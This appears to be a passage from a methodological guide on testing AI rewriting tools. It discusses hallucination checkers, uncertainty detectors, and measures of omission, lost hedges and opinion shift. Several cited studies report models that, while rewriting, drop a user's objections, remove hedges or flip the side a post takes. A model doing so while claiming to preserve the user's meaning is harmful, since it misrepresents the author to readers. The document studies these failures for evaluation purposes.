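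They compared these checkers on FaStFact-Bench, a set of 6,954 claims with human labels. The last column of the table shows how often each checker accepted a claim that people had labelled unsupported.

| Checker | Searches per text | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 without search | 0 | 70.7 | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0 | 72.2 | 42.1% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.6 | 47.4% |
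| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 65.6% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9 | 50.3% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 69.3 | 48.1% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36.3% |
| EAVer (based on Qwen3-8B) | 3.1 | 74.1 | 35.9% |

None of the five older systems, which all ran on GPT-4.1, beat GPT-4.1 alone on macro-F1. All except SAFE accepted fewer unsupported claims than GPT-4.1 alone, so searching seems to have made them stricter, and they presumably rejected more true claims as well. Training made a much bigger difference, reducing the share of unsupported claims that Qwen3-8B accepted from 89.7% to 35.9%.

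That is still more than a third of the unsupported claims, and it is the result for the best checker in the table. The figures also leave out some failures, because a verdict counts only if the checker's claim closely matches the wording of a human-labelled claim.

### Why precision rewards saying little

The usual summary score is precision, the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims checked. Suppose one expansion adds 50 claims, of which 45 are supported, and another adds 3 claims, all supported. The first scores 90% and the second 100%, even though the user asked for a longer text and the second adds little.

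*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much deletion alone can raise accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote biographies in which 72% of the claims were correct. Removing the half of the claims with the lowest confidence scores raised accuracy to about 90%. For every 100 original claims, the filter removed roughly 23 false claims and 27 true ones, leaving 50 claims of which about 45 were correct.

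The paper that introduced SAFE proposed correcting for this by including recall in the score. The tester chooses K, the number of supported claims a good answer should contain. An output with S supported claims has a recall of S/K, capped at 1, and its final score is the F1 of precision and recall. With K = 50, the longer expansion scores 0.90 and the shorter one 0.11. K is a judgement about how much the user wanted, so the tester should base it on the request and fix it before testing starts. Padding the text with trivial true facts will still raise the score until the number of supported claims reaches K.

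### Additions that a search can't settle

The researcher's unpublished trial has no web page, so a search for "the trial lasted 12 weeks" should find nothing. The checker may then correctly return "unsupported", but it might instead find a different trial of the same drug that did last 12 weeks, and accept the claim. Searching can also reveal the user's private information to the search company. It seems safer to identify claims about the user's own affairs before searching, and compare them only with the source.

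| Addition | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Private fact | "The reminders go out 48 hours before each visit" | Compare with the source, and count it as an error if absent |
| Opinion | "The new system was worth the money" | Check whether the user expressed it |
| Prediction | "Missed appointments will keep falling" | Check whether the user made it, or whether the text attributes it to a published forecast |
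| Public fact | "Trials usually measure pain by asking patients to rate it" | Search |

Published scores mostly cover the last row. Bouchard and colleagues discard subjective claims because nobody can definitively verify them, and Zheng and colleagues removed persona and creative-writing texts from one of their two test sets. These exclusions are reasonable for a test of factual accuracy, but in a rewrite an invented opinion can be worse than a wrong date, because readers will think the user holds it. If the expansion of the clinic note adds that the system "was worth the money", the precision score from a checker that skips opinions won't change.

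A prediction can contain a part that can be checked. For example, "Analysts expect clinics to spend more on reminders" is a claim about what analysts have published, so a search could confirm it even if nobody knows whether the analysts are right.

### Estimating how sure the model was

A model that has learned a fact well should produce it consistently, while one that is guessing may guess differently each time. Detectors based on this idea need no outside evidence, but they differ in how much access to the model they need:

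| Signal | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | One extra reply, in which the model rates its own answer |
| Sampling agreement | The text of several outputs for the same request |
| Token probability | The probability of each token in the output |
| Semantic entropy | Several outputs, usually with their probabilities |
| Internal probe | The numbers inside the model, and examples to train the probe |

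Anyone can use the first two with a commercial chatbot. Some commercial services also supply token probabilities. Internal probes require either downloadable model weights or the cooperation of the company that runs the model.

*Sampling agreement.* SelfCheckGPT (2023) generates several more outputs for the same request and checks whether they agree with the original. In one version, an entailment classifier takes a sampled output as the premise and a sentence of the original as the hypothesis. If there are K samples, the score for sentence j is

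(1/K) × Σₖ P(sample k contradicts sentence j)

and the score for the whole output can be the highest of its sentence scores. If an expansion of the clinic note states that the first text message was sent in 1992, and four of five samples give other years, the sentence gets a high score. If the samples never mention the first text message, they don't contradict it, and the sentence passes.

*Token probability.* A common measure is perplexity. For an output of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T, it is

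exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln pₜ)

A higher perplexity means that the model assigned its output a lower average probability per token. But the average can hide one doubtful word. Suppose a ten-token sentence has nine tokens with a probability of 0.95 and a year with a probability of 0.2. Its perplexity is 1.23, slightly lower than the 1.25 of a sentence whose ten tokens each have a probability of 0.8 only because other wordings were possible.

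Token probabilities can also look far too confident. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a multiple-choice question that Qwen 0.5B, a very small model, answered with "D". The measured uncertainty about that token was zero. Five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, and the right answer was B. (A token with a probability near 1 should almost never vary like this under the same settings, so the two measurements probably used different ones.)

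*Semantic entropy.* Comparing samples word for word would treat "15 pages" and "fifteen pages" as a disagreement, to use an example from *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025). Semantic entropy avoids this by first grouping answers with the same meaning. A program samples several answers, puts two in the same cluster if each entails the other, and works out the probability p of each cluster, either from the share of samples in it or from the model's own probabilities. The entropy is then

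H = −Σ p ln p

Suppose the tester asks for the year of the first text message ten times. If eight answers are 1992, one is 1991 and one is 1993, then H = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.64. If all ten answers differ, H = ln 10, or about 2.30, the highest possible value for ten samples. If all ten agree, H is 0.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict whether a language model's output is wrong. Its input is the model's hidden state, the long list of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Some probes learn from outputs labelled correct or hallucinated. A semantic entropy probe learns from outputs labelled as having high or low semantic entropy, so after training it can estimate the entropy without sampling. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026), a study of code generation, tests reading the hidden state just before the model writes anything and at the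 second-to-last token, when the answer is nearly complete.

### When good outputs differ and false ones agree

Sampling works for the year of the first text message because there is one right answer. If the tester instead asks ten times for an expansion of the clinic note with useful background, one output might discuss why people miss appointments, another how long staff take to learn new software, and another why some patients prefer the phone. If no two outputs mean the same thing, H is 2.30, the same as for ten different guesses at a year, even if every sentence is accurate.

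Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026) use semantic entropy to measure creativity in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*. They sampled ten continuations at each step of a task and calculated the entropy over their meanings. People also compared three models on 50 problems that called for unusual uses of everyday objects, and chose which model had shown the wider range of ideas. Semantic entropy agreed with their choices better than four other measures of variety did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 against 0.34 to 0.49. This agreement is only moderate, but it shows that high entropy on an open-ended task can reflect a range of ideas that users want.

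The opposite failure is more dangerous. If all ten expansions state that the reminders go out 48 hours ahead, because that arrangement is common on the web, H for that detail is 0 and the invention looks safe. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) report in *Semantic Energy* that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers on which all samples agreed were wrong. Taking more samples doesn't help when the model repeats the same mistake.

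Ma and colleagues address this by using the raw scores that a model computes before converting them to probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between scores, so two tokens with scores of 12 and 11 get the same probabilities as two with scores of 2 and 1. They argue that higher raw scores indicate more familiar material, so the lost information can help separate a well-learned answer from a repeated guess. They tested two models on short factual questions in English and Chinese. When all the samples agreed, semantic entropy was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 50 out of 100), while their measure scored between 59 and 67. This is an improvement, but a tester relying on it would still miss many repeated errors.

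*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) tries to separate two reasons a model's answers vary. It generates several clarified versions of an unclear question and samples the same number of answers to each. The entropy of all the answers together is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the answers to each clarified version is attributed to the model's lack of knowledge, and the rest to the unclear question.

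For example, suppose the note's "found it slow" could mean slow to load or too many steps, and we draw five samples for each reading. If all five agree within each reading but the two readings give different answers, the total entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, and the average entropy within a reading is 0. The method therefore attributes the full 0.69 to the note's ambiguity, and a detector would correctly avoid labeling the model unsure. But this only helps if the clarification settles what the output should contain. Even "write a paragraph about text reminders" has many good answers, so the samples would still differ.

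### Scoring one claim at a time

Another way to deal with variety is to score each claim separately instead of comparing whole outputs. A reply to "Who is George Orwell?" may contain a dozen claims, some right and some wrong. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) points out that most uncertainty methods can't score individual claims directly, because their designers tested them on short answers.

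Bouchard and colleagues compared several ways to adapt the idea. They had five models write biographies and short factual texts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, with ten extra samples for each. Two of the methods matter most for rewriting:

- *Claim-response* scoring calculates how strongly each sampled text entails the claim, and averages the results. A claim that appears in nine of ten samples gets a score of around 0.9.
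- *Claim-question* scoring turns the claim into a question, has the model answer it several times, and measures how well the answers agree.

Claim-response scoring was best or within 0.01 of the best in all ten combinations of model and dataset. The top AUROC in each combination was between 0.67 and 0.80, while the best versions of claim-question scoring reached only 0.56 to 0.65. For a text with 25 claims, claim-question scoring also needed 176 extra model outputs, compared with 11 for claim-response scoring.

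The result was poor partly because many single claims don't make good questions. For the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor", the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" also has the correct answers comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so a model can give a different true answer each time and look unsure. The question "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" gives the answer away. The researchers found that a sentence listing all her professions works better, because the complete list is then the only right answer.

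Claim-response and claim-question scoring have different weaknesses when applied to expansions. Biographies of the same person tend to repeat the same main facts, so a claim that appears in only one sample is suspicious. But ten expansions of the clinic note may each add different background, and a true sentence about staff training might appear in only one of them. Claim-response scoring would give it about 0.1, the same as an invented detail that appeared once. Claim-question scoring doesn't depend on the other outputs covering the same topic, so it should suit precise details better. For example, if the tester gives the model the clinic note and asks five times how long before a visit the reminders go out, the answers may be "24 hours" once, "48 hours" once and "not stated" three times. Vaguer additions, such as "staff often need time to adjust", would be much harder to turn into a question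 with one answer.

For the factual texts, Bouchard and colleagues also chose the subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles in their categories. Models probably know more about these subjects than about the background to an ordinary work email, so the scores may not apply to such emails.

Testers can still save money by using uncertainty scores to decide which public claims to search for first. EAVer does this, but its results show why testers shouldn't fully trust confident claims. On one test set, its verdicts were right for 85.1% of the claims it had rated high-confidence, 67.3% of the medium ones and 80.4% of the low ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that low-confidence claims often contain rare names or technical terms, which make searches precise. A sensible plan is to search for all the doubtful claims and a random sample of the confident ones.

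### OpenHalDet

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, June 2026) is the broadest comparison of these uncertainty-based detectors. It tests 16 detectors on 17 datasets, with the main set of outputs produced by four fairly small models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Every detector judged the same outputs, and those that needed samples used the same five per request. This removes many of the differences in set-up that make separate papers hard to compare.

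GPT-4o-mini compared each output with reference answers and any context, then labelled it as correct, hallucinated or an abstention. Each label covered the whole output, so a single false claim could get a long answer labelled as hallucinated. Li and colleagues left abstentions out of the scores.

Their main measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), here out of 100. The curve plots the share of hallucinations that a detector catches against the share of correct outputs it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen correct output. Suppose two hallucinated outputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The hallucination scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 83 out of 100.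 A high AUROC means that the detector ranks outputs well, but the tester still has to find a threshold that works.

The datasets closest to rewriting are XSum and RAGTruth. XSum asks for a one-sentence summary of a news article, and RAGTruth tests *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a model writes from documents that a search has supplied. For comparison, TriviaQA asks for short factual answers. Averaging the published AUROC scores over the four models gives:

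| Detector | TriviaQA | All eight question-answering sets | RAGTruth | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 69.6 | 64.5 | 63.2 | 53.2 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 85.7 | 67.2 | 67.4 | 63.1 |
| Perplexity | 82.0 | 70.3 | 68.9 | 57.9 |
| Semantic entropy | 73.2 | 61.5 | 57.7 | 53.1 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 79.5 | 71.1 | 59.7 | 59.7 |
| SAPLMA (probe) | 86.6 | 78.0 | 74.5 | 63.3 |
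| MIND (probe) | 87.7 | 77.4 | 72.8 | 63.7 |
| PRISM (probe) | 87.4 | 75.2 | 67.9 | 65.5 |

TriviaQA is unusually easy, so comparing the two longer tasks with it alone exaggerates their difficulty. The average over all eight question-answering sets is a fairer baseline. Against that average, SelfCheckGPT and perplexity do about as well on RAGTruth as on questions, while the probes lose some of their advantage. XSum is clearly harder for almost every detector. No detector reached 70 on it with any of the four models, whereas each model had at least one detector above 85 on TriviaQA.

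Semantic entropy is close to useless on XSum here. One likely reason is that summaries of the same article can pick different main points, even when people write them. Li and colleagues' calculation may be another. They weighted each sample by the model's probability for the whole output, and these probabilities can differ enormously between longer texts. If one sample has a log-probability of −40 and another −50, the first gets about 22,000 times as much weight, so the entropy is almost zero even if the two disagree. Counting the samples in each cluster instead would avoid this problem.

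The low XSum scores may also reflect poor labels. XSum uses the BBC introductions that Maynez and colleagues examined, most of which contain information missing from the article. GPT-4o-mini used these introductions as reference answers, so it could have marked a summary as correct when it matched the introduction but the article didn't support it. A detector that correctly flagged that summary as unsupported would then be marked wrong. The test also had only 200 summaries. For SelfCheckGPT with Llama-3.2-3B, the 95% confidence interval on XSum runs from 63 to 77, so small differences between detectors are hard to interpret.

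Weak detectors may be even weaker than their reported AUROCs indicate. Li and colleagues used the test data to decide whether a high score from each detector should mean "hallucinated" or "correct". A detector that ranked the outputs backwards, with an AUROC of 45, would therefore be reported as 55, which is why no AUROC in the main results falls below 50. A tester with new, unlabelled outputs has to choose the direction beforehand.

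The probes in the last three rows also had the advantage of being trained on labelled outputs from the same dataset as the test. Someone using one on a rewriting tool would probably need to label several hundred rewrites first. Perplexity needs no labels and takes little compute. On one graphics processor with the smallest model, it took 4.5 seconds for up to 100 outputs, while SelfCheckGPT took more than seven minutes, nearly all of it spent generating samples.

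More access to the model did not reliably produce better results. For Llama-3.2-3B, detectors that used only text averaged 66.1 over all datasets, compared with 66.5 for those that used probabilities and 65.9 for those that used internal states. Scores varied widely among the internal-state probes, with MIND at 75.5 and CCS at 56.7. Asking the model to state its confidence scored 58.0, well below the 68 to 69 of the methods that compared samples.

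Li and colleagues also ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only on seven datasets, which did not include XSum or RAGTruth. Current commercial models are much stronger than any in the study, and they may make different mistakes and repeat them more consistently.

OpenHalDet's biggest gap for a tester of rewriting tools is that it includes no paraphrasing, grammar correction or other editing, and no expansion of a user's text. It covers questions, summaries, retrieved documents, mathematics, science, programming, the use of software tools and multilingual reading. Detectors that rely on agreement between samples already struggle on XSum, whose single-sentence summaries leave much less room for variety than a 300-word article based on the clinic note.

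## Measuring omission and shifts of opinion, emphasis and certainty

A rewrite can pass every check on its claims and still misrepresent its author. Suppose a model turns the clinic manager's note into this:

> We tried the new booking system in two of our clinics for six weeks, and missed appointments fell.

The note supports everything in this sentence, so a source check would give it a perfect score. But the manager wrote that missed appointments fell "a bit", suggested a possible reason, and reported complaints from staff and patients. Someone who read only the rewrite would probably think the trial had gone well.

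The check misses this because it covers only the claims in the output, so it can't detect what was omitted. It also tests each claim separately, so it can't detect that only the favorable ones remain.

### Omission and emphasis

To measure omission, a tester runs the check in the other direction, from the claims in the source to the output.

| Claim in the note | Does the rewrite support it? |
|---|---|
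| The trial took place in two clinics | Yes |
| It lasted six weeks | Yes |
| Missed appointments fell a bit | No, "a bit" is gone |
| The text reminders were perhaps the reason | No |
| Staff at Northfield found the system slow | No |
| Some patients still prefer to phone | No |

The rewrite covers two of the six claims, or 33%. Some claims matter more than others, so the tester can give each claim i a weight wᵢ. If sᵢ is 1 when the output supports the claim and 0 when it doesn't, then

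coverage = Σ wᵢsᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

If the first two claims each have a weight of 1 and the other four each have a weight of 2, coverage falls to 20%. Ideally, the author of the source should set the weights before seeing any output, because a lost claim can look unimportant once the text reads well without it. Coverage should be 100% for a correction or a strict paraphrase. A 20-word summary can't reach that, so the tester should list in advance the few claims it must keep.

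A rewrite's emphasis depends on which claims it omits. A student in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues listed four benefits of self-driving cars and four objections, wrote that both sides had valid points, and came down in favour. When the researchers asked GPT-5-mini for a general revision, it kept some version of all four benefits. It replaced the objections with a remark that the technology is "imperfect" and needs regulation, and it dropped the statement that both sides had valid points. The conclusion is still in favour, so comparing conclusions would not reveal the change, but calculating coverage separately for the benefits and the objections would.

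Counting words is an easier way to measure emphasis. Using a dictionary that links English words to emotions, Abdulhai and colleagues found that the models' general revisions contained 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative ones. The students' own revisions typically changed these counts by less than 5%. Such counts ignore context, so "not safe" may count as positive because it contains "safe".

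For a large collection, a judge model can label the topics each text raises. Abdulhai and colleagues did this with 18,000 peer reviews of 9,000 conference papers, choosing papers with one review by a person and one by a model. The model-written reviews were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility, while the human ones more often discussed clarity. The model-written reviews were not rewrites of the human ones, but a tester could use the same method to compare source texts with a model's outputs.

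### Certainty and scope

The simplest test for lost hedges is to count words such as "perhaps" and "may" before and after the rewrite. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used a list of 134 single words and 45 phrases to generate hedged sentences in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, and a tester could count with a similar list. But a sentence can express doubt without any of the listed words, as in their example "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship". The count can also stay the same while the meaning changes. If a rewrite of the clinic note drops "perhaps" from the explanation and writes that staff "may" have found the system slow, the number of hedges is unchanged but both claims are wrong.

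A more reliable method is to pair each claim in the source with its restatement and mark the restatement as weaker, equal or stronger. If 12 of 100 restatements are stronger and 4 are weaker, 16% have changed in certainty, and the net shift is 8 percentage points towards certainty. The tester needs both figures, because 8 stronger and 8 weaker restatements would also be 16 errors but would give a net shift of zero.

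The same method works for changes of scope, such as "some patients" becoming "most patients". Summaries of research often widen the scope in less obvious ways. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They checked whether the summaries dropped the limits on a result, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a result into a recommendation. "The drug reduced pain in some of our patients" might become "the drug reduces pain", or "doctors should prescribe the drug". Even when prompted for accuracy, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B generalised too far in 26% to 73% of cases.

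Peters and Chin-Yee compared models' summaries with people's. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for the models (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The ratio of frequencies is smaller than the odds ratio. If 20% of the human summaries contained a broad generalisation, an odds ratio of 4.85 would imply about 55% of the models' summaries, or 2.7 times as many. Some readers may also take the present tense as a convention of summaries, not as a stronger claim. The newer models in the study tended to do worse than the older ones, but all of them have since been superseded, so a tester should measure this again on current models.

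### Distance between embeddings

Comparing claims takes time, so many researchers compare whole texts through their embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*. If a and b are the embeddings of two texts, it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |a| is the length of a. The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and lower when they diverge.

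Embeddings are good for detecting that two texts have the same topic, but much worse for detecting that they disagree. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence states that additional funding "may be available" for certain grants. The similarity between this sentence and a version that says "may very well be available" is 0.96. Negating one of the two sentences raises it to 0.98.

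Truong and colleagues compared the sentence "Global warming is real" with three others. They used a popular embedding model, MPNet, and a version that they had trained further on negated and hedged sentences:

| Meaning of the other sentence | MPNet | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming is certainly real | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| The evidence for it is too weak | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| It is a hoax | 0.81 | 0.39 |

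MPNet scores the sentence that calls global warming a hoax as closer to the original than the one that strongly agrees with it. Truong and colleagues attribute such errors to how embedding models learn from the words that surround each word. Opposites such as "real" and "hoax" tend to appear in similar surroundings. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) adds that researchers in this field define similarity mainly by topic and leave out negation.

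The further training helps the model detect reversed meanings, but it may not help with lost hedges. It taught the model to place "I will probably go to school" close to "I will go to school" and far from "I will not go to school". That suits a search engine, but someone testing a rewriting tool needs to distinguish the first two sentences.

Testers should calibrate a similarity threshold before using it. They can delete a hedge, reverse a conclusion or change a name in some source texts, then score the altered versions against the originals. If a reversed conclusion scores 0.98, a threshold of 0.95 would not detect it.

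### How models moved 86 essays

Abdulhai and colleagues used embeddings to compare how students and models revise essays. Each student had written a draft, received comments from an expert, and revised the draft. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, then plotted how far and in what direction each revision moved the essay in embedding space.

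The students' revisions moved the essays short distances in many directions. The models' revisions moved them further and mostly in one direction, to a part of the plot where there were no human essays. The pattern was similar with a second embedding model. It is a *directional shift*, a change that tends the same way across many texts. A tester can put a number on it by writing dᵢ for the change in essay i's embedding and calculating

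consistency = |average of dᵢ| ÷ average of |dᵢ|

This is 1 if every essay moves in the same direction, and near 0 if the movements cancel out.

The plot doesn't show what the essays moved towards. Under the general request, the models also used 40% to 60% fewer pronouns and 57% to 90% more adjectives, and an embedding reflects such changes of style as well as changes of argument. The plot also shows only the two dimensions along which the texts vary most, and these may be the ones that distinguish a model's prose from a student's.

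The names of the requests can mislead too. The researchers describe the "minimal" request as asking only for necessary corrections, but the prompt told the model to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count. That is closer to a paraphrase, and the essays moved almost as far as they did under expansion:

| Model, with the expert's comments | Shift under "minimal" | Shift under expansion |
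|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.225 | 0.199 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.312 | 0.354 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.294 | 0.383 |

The grammar prompt was narrower, but the expert's comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, which gave the models a reason to change more than the grammar. With the comments, grammar edits by Gemini and GPT-5-mini moved the essays by 0.033 and 0.042, measured with the other embedding model. Without them, the essays moved by 0.012 and 0.013, about a third as far. Some of this remaining movement must come from the corrections themselves.

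The most serious finding is that grammar edits sometimes changed a student's conclusion. Abdulhai and colleagues write that this happened frequently, but they give examples and no rate. A rate would be fairly easy to measure, since three models editing 86 essays for grammar produce only 258 edited essays. Annotators could label the conclusion of each draft and each edited essay without knowing which was which.

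### Neutral essays about money and happiness

In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 55 people to a group that could use GPT-4o-mini and 45 to a group that could not. In the group with access, 28 people used the model lightly or not at all, and 27 were heavy users, which broadly meant that the model had generated at least 40% of their text. GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral on the claim that money leads to happiness.

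The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than among people who wrote without the model. For example, if 30% of the essays written without the model had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been neutral.

Random assignment determined who could use the model, but the participants decided how much to rely on it. People without a firm view about money and happiness may be more willing to let a model write the essay, and their essays might have been neutral anyway. The questionnaire before the task covered writing habits and attitudes to AI, but not the essay question, so nobody can compare the essays with what the participants thought. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't would remove the self-selection, although the light users would dilute any effect.

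The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than the other group rated theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays.

### Do rewrites preserve meaning after all?

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish thousands of texts, including Reddit stories, research abstracts and speeches from the US Congress, using prompts such as requests to rephrase a text or make it clearer. In 87% of cases, the rewrite and the original had a cosine similarity above 0.95. The study appeared in a journal in August 2026. According to Nature Asia's press summary, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the models made writing more similar "without changing the overall meaning".

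A score of 0.95 is weak evidence for this, because a rewrite keeps the topic and most of the content and so should score highly even if it changes one important claim. Sourati and colleagues did not report how their embedding model scores texts with reversed conclusions or missing hedges, and it is a different model from the one that scored the negated funding sentence at 0.98.

Four of the authors also rated 20 pairs of Reddit texts from 1 (mostly different) to 3 (only minor differences). The average was 2.97, so only two or three of the 80 ratings were below 3. But the texts were fiction, where a lost hedge seldom matters, and a rater could reasonably count one as a minor difference. With only 20 pairs, the true share of altered texts could also have been as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), even if all 20 rewrites had been faultless.

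The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Abdulhai and colleagues compared essays on a single subject, so most of the variation in their plots comes from differences in style and argument. Sourati and colleagues measured the overall similarity of each pair of texts, which depends largely on the topic. The same edit could easily look large on the first measure and tiny on the second. The first study also included the expert's comments and requests for new material, while the second used only requests for polishing.

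Other results from Sourati and colleagues suggest a directional shift. They trained classifiers to predict authors' traits from the original texts, then applied them to the rewrites. The classifiers labelled congressional speakers as Democrats more often after rewriting, even when the speakers were Republicans. This doesn't prove that the rewritten speeches argued for different policies. The classifiers were only moderately accurate on the originals, with an F1 of 0.66 against 0.49 for guessing. The speeches also go back to the 1870s, so a model that modernises an old speech could change the predicted party without changing the speaker's position.

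Settling the disagreement would require applying both measures to the same rewrites and having people compare the claims. Until then, Sourati and colleagues' result is good evidence that polished texts stay on topic, but it doesn't rule out the kinds of change Abdulhai and colleagues describe.

### Scoring the opinion itself

Embeddings can measure opinion better if the researcher compares each text with labelled examples of both sides. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, scored texts in four steps:

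1. For each topic, average the embeddings of human-written texts in favour, and separately average those against.
2. Embed the new text and calculate its cosine similarity to each average. Call these F (in favour) and A (against).
3. Convert the two similarities into a score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), using exp(F/t) ÷ (exp(F/t) + exp(A/t)), where t is a setting fitted to labelled texts.
4. Repeat with five embedding models and average the scores, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

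This procedure identified the correct side for 87% of human-written social media posts and 90% of single-sentence arguments. The bias is the rewrite's score minus the original text's score.

Nine models improved existing posts or drafted new ones from the arguments, on 13 contested topics in all. Their instructions included "keeping the user's voice and meaning". When improving posts, Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, shifted the opinions expressed towards approval of abortion, feminism, Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and the idea that climate change is real, and against atheism. Most of the other models had similar biases, though on a few topics the bias was not statistically significant.

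Added enthusiasm may partly explain why a model would favour both Clinton and Trump, which a simple political lean doesn't explain. One person who planned to vote for Clinton had asked her campaign to stop sending emails. Another model, Qwen3-32B, turned this into a cheerful request that included "Can't wait to vote for you", and the score rose from 0.72 to 0.98. The voter's choice is the same in both versions, but the rewrite sounds more enthusiastic.

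Tsirtsis and colleagues left out of their main analysis any post that changed sides, because a user would be unlikely to publish it. For a tester, these are the most serious errors. The table shows how often improved posts changed sides for Gemma and for GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the study:

| Topic | Gemma, against to in favour | Gemma, in favour to against | Luna, against to in favour | Luna, in favour to against |
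|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Climate change is real | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

Some of these changes may be scoring errors, but others are clearly real. In one, Ministral 3 8B turned a sarcastic post tagged "#climatechangehoax" into a sincere warning about melting ice. Luna's rewrites changed sides much less often than Gemma's, and on atheism the changes went slightly more often in the opposite direction, so a bias found in one model may not apply to another.

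Asking a model for its opinion is also a poor substitute for testing its edits. Tsirtsis and colleagues had models write a statement about each topic and scored the statements in the same way. Across model-topic pairs, the correlation between a model's stated opinion and its editing bias was 0.41, so stated opinions account for only about 17% of the variation in bias. The models expressed favourable opinions of atheism, for example, but tended to move posts against it.

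### How instructions change the bias

To check their scores, Tsirtsis and colleagues added a political viewpoint to Gemma's instructions, in steps from "You strongly support conservative views" to "You strongly support liberal views". The bias moved as expected. For example, the shift in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed as the instructions became more conservative. This is good evidence that the scores respond to opinion, but it doesn't establish that a measured shift of zero means no change in opinion. If polished writing always scored a little higher than ordinary posts, every result would be too high by the same amount, and the scores would still rise and fall with the instructions.

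A company's instructions to its model can also introduce bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied a feature of the social network X that uses the model Grok to add context to posts. Using 39 posts on each side of the abortion debate, they found that Grok supported the writer's view about 24 percentage points more often when the post was against abortion. The gap shrank by 20 points when they removed a guideline that encouraged "challenging mainstream narratives". The task was to explain posts, not rewrite them, but the result shows why a tester should use the product's full instructions.

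Tsirtsis and colleagues also modelled what might happen if many people used the same biased editor. In their model, people repeatedly average their initial opinion with the edited opinions of those they follow. Suppose everyone gives their initial opinion weight λ, influence is evenly balanced across the network, and the editor keeps a fraction m of each opinion and replaces the rest with its own neutral point. The average opinion then shifts by (1 − λ) ÷ (1 − m(1 − λ)) times the bias of a single edit. With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.8, this multiplier is about 1.6. In simulations on real social networks, with editing patterns estimated from Gemma, it was as high as 8.9. These figures depend on strong assumptions, including that people who use the editor apply it to everything they post.

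### What readers notice

Automatic scores don't measure whether readers would notice the difference. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked readers directly in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 people in the UK wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's paragraph, from bullet points, or only from a rating of how strongly the writer agreed. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion. More than 10,000 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

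On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. The increase in confidence was 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs were among the least confident, but only 2.6 for those who already sounded confident. A rewriting tool could therefore pass a test on firmly worded sources and still remove the doubt from hesitant ones.

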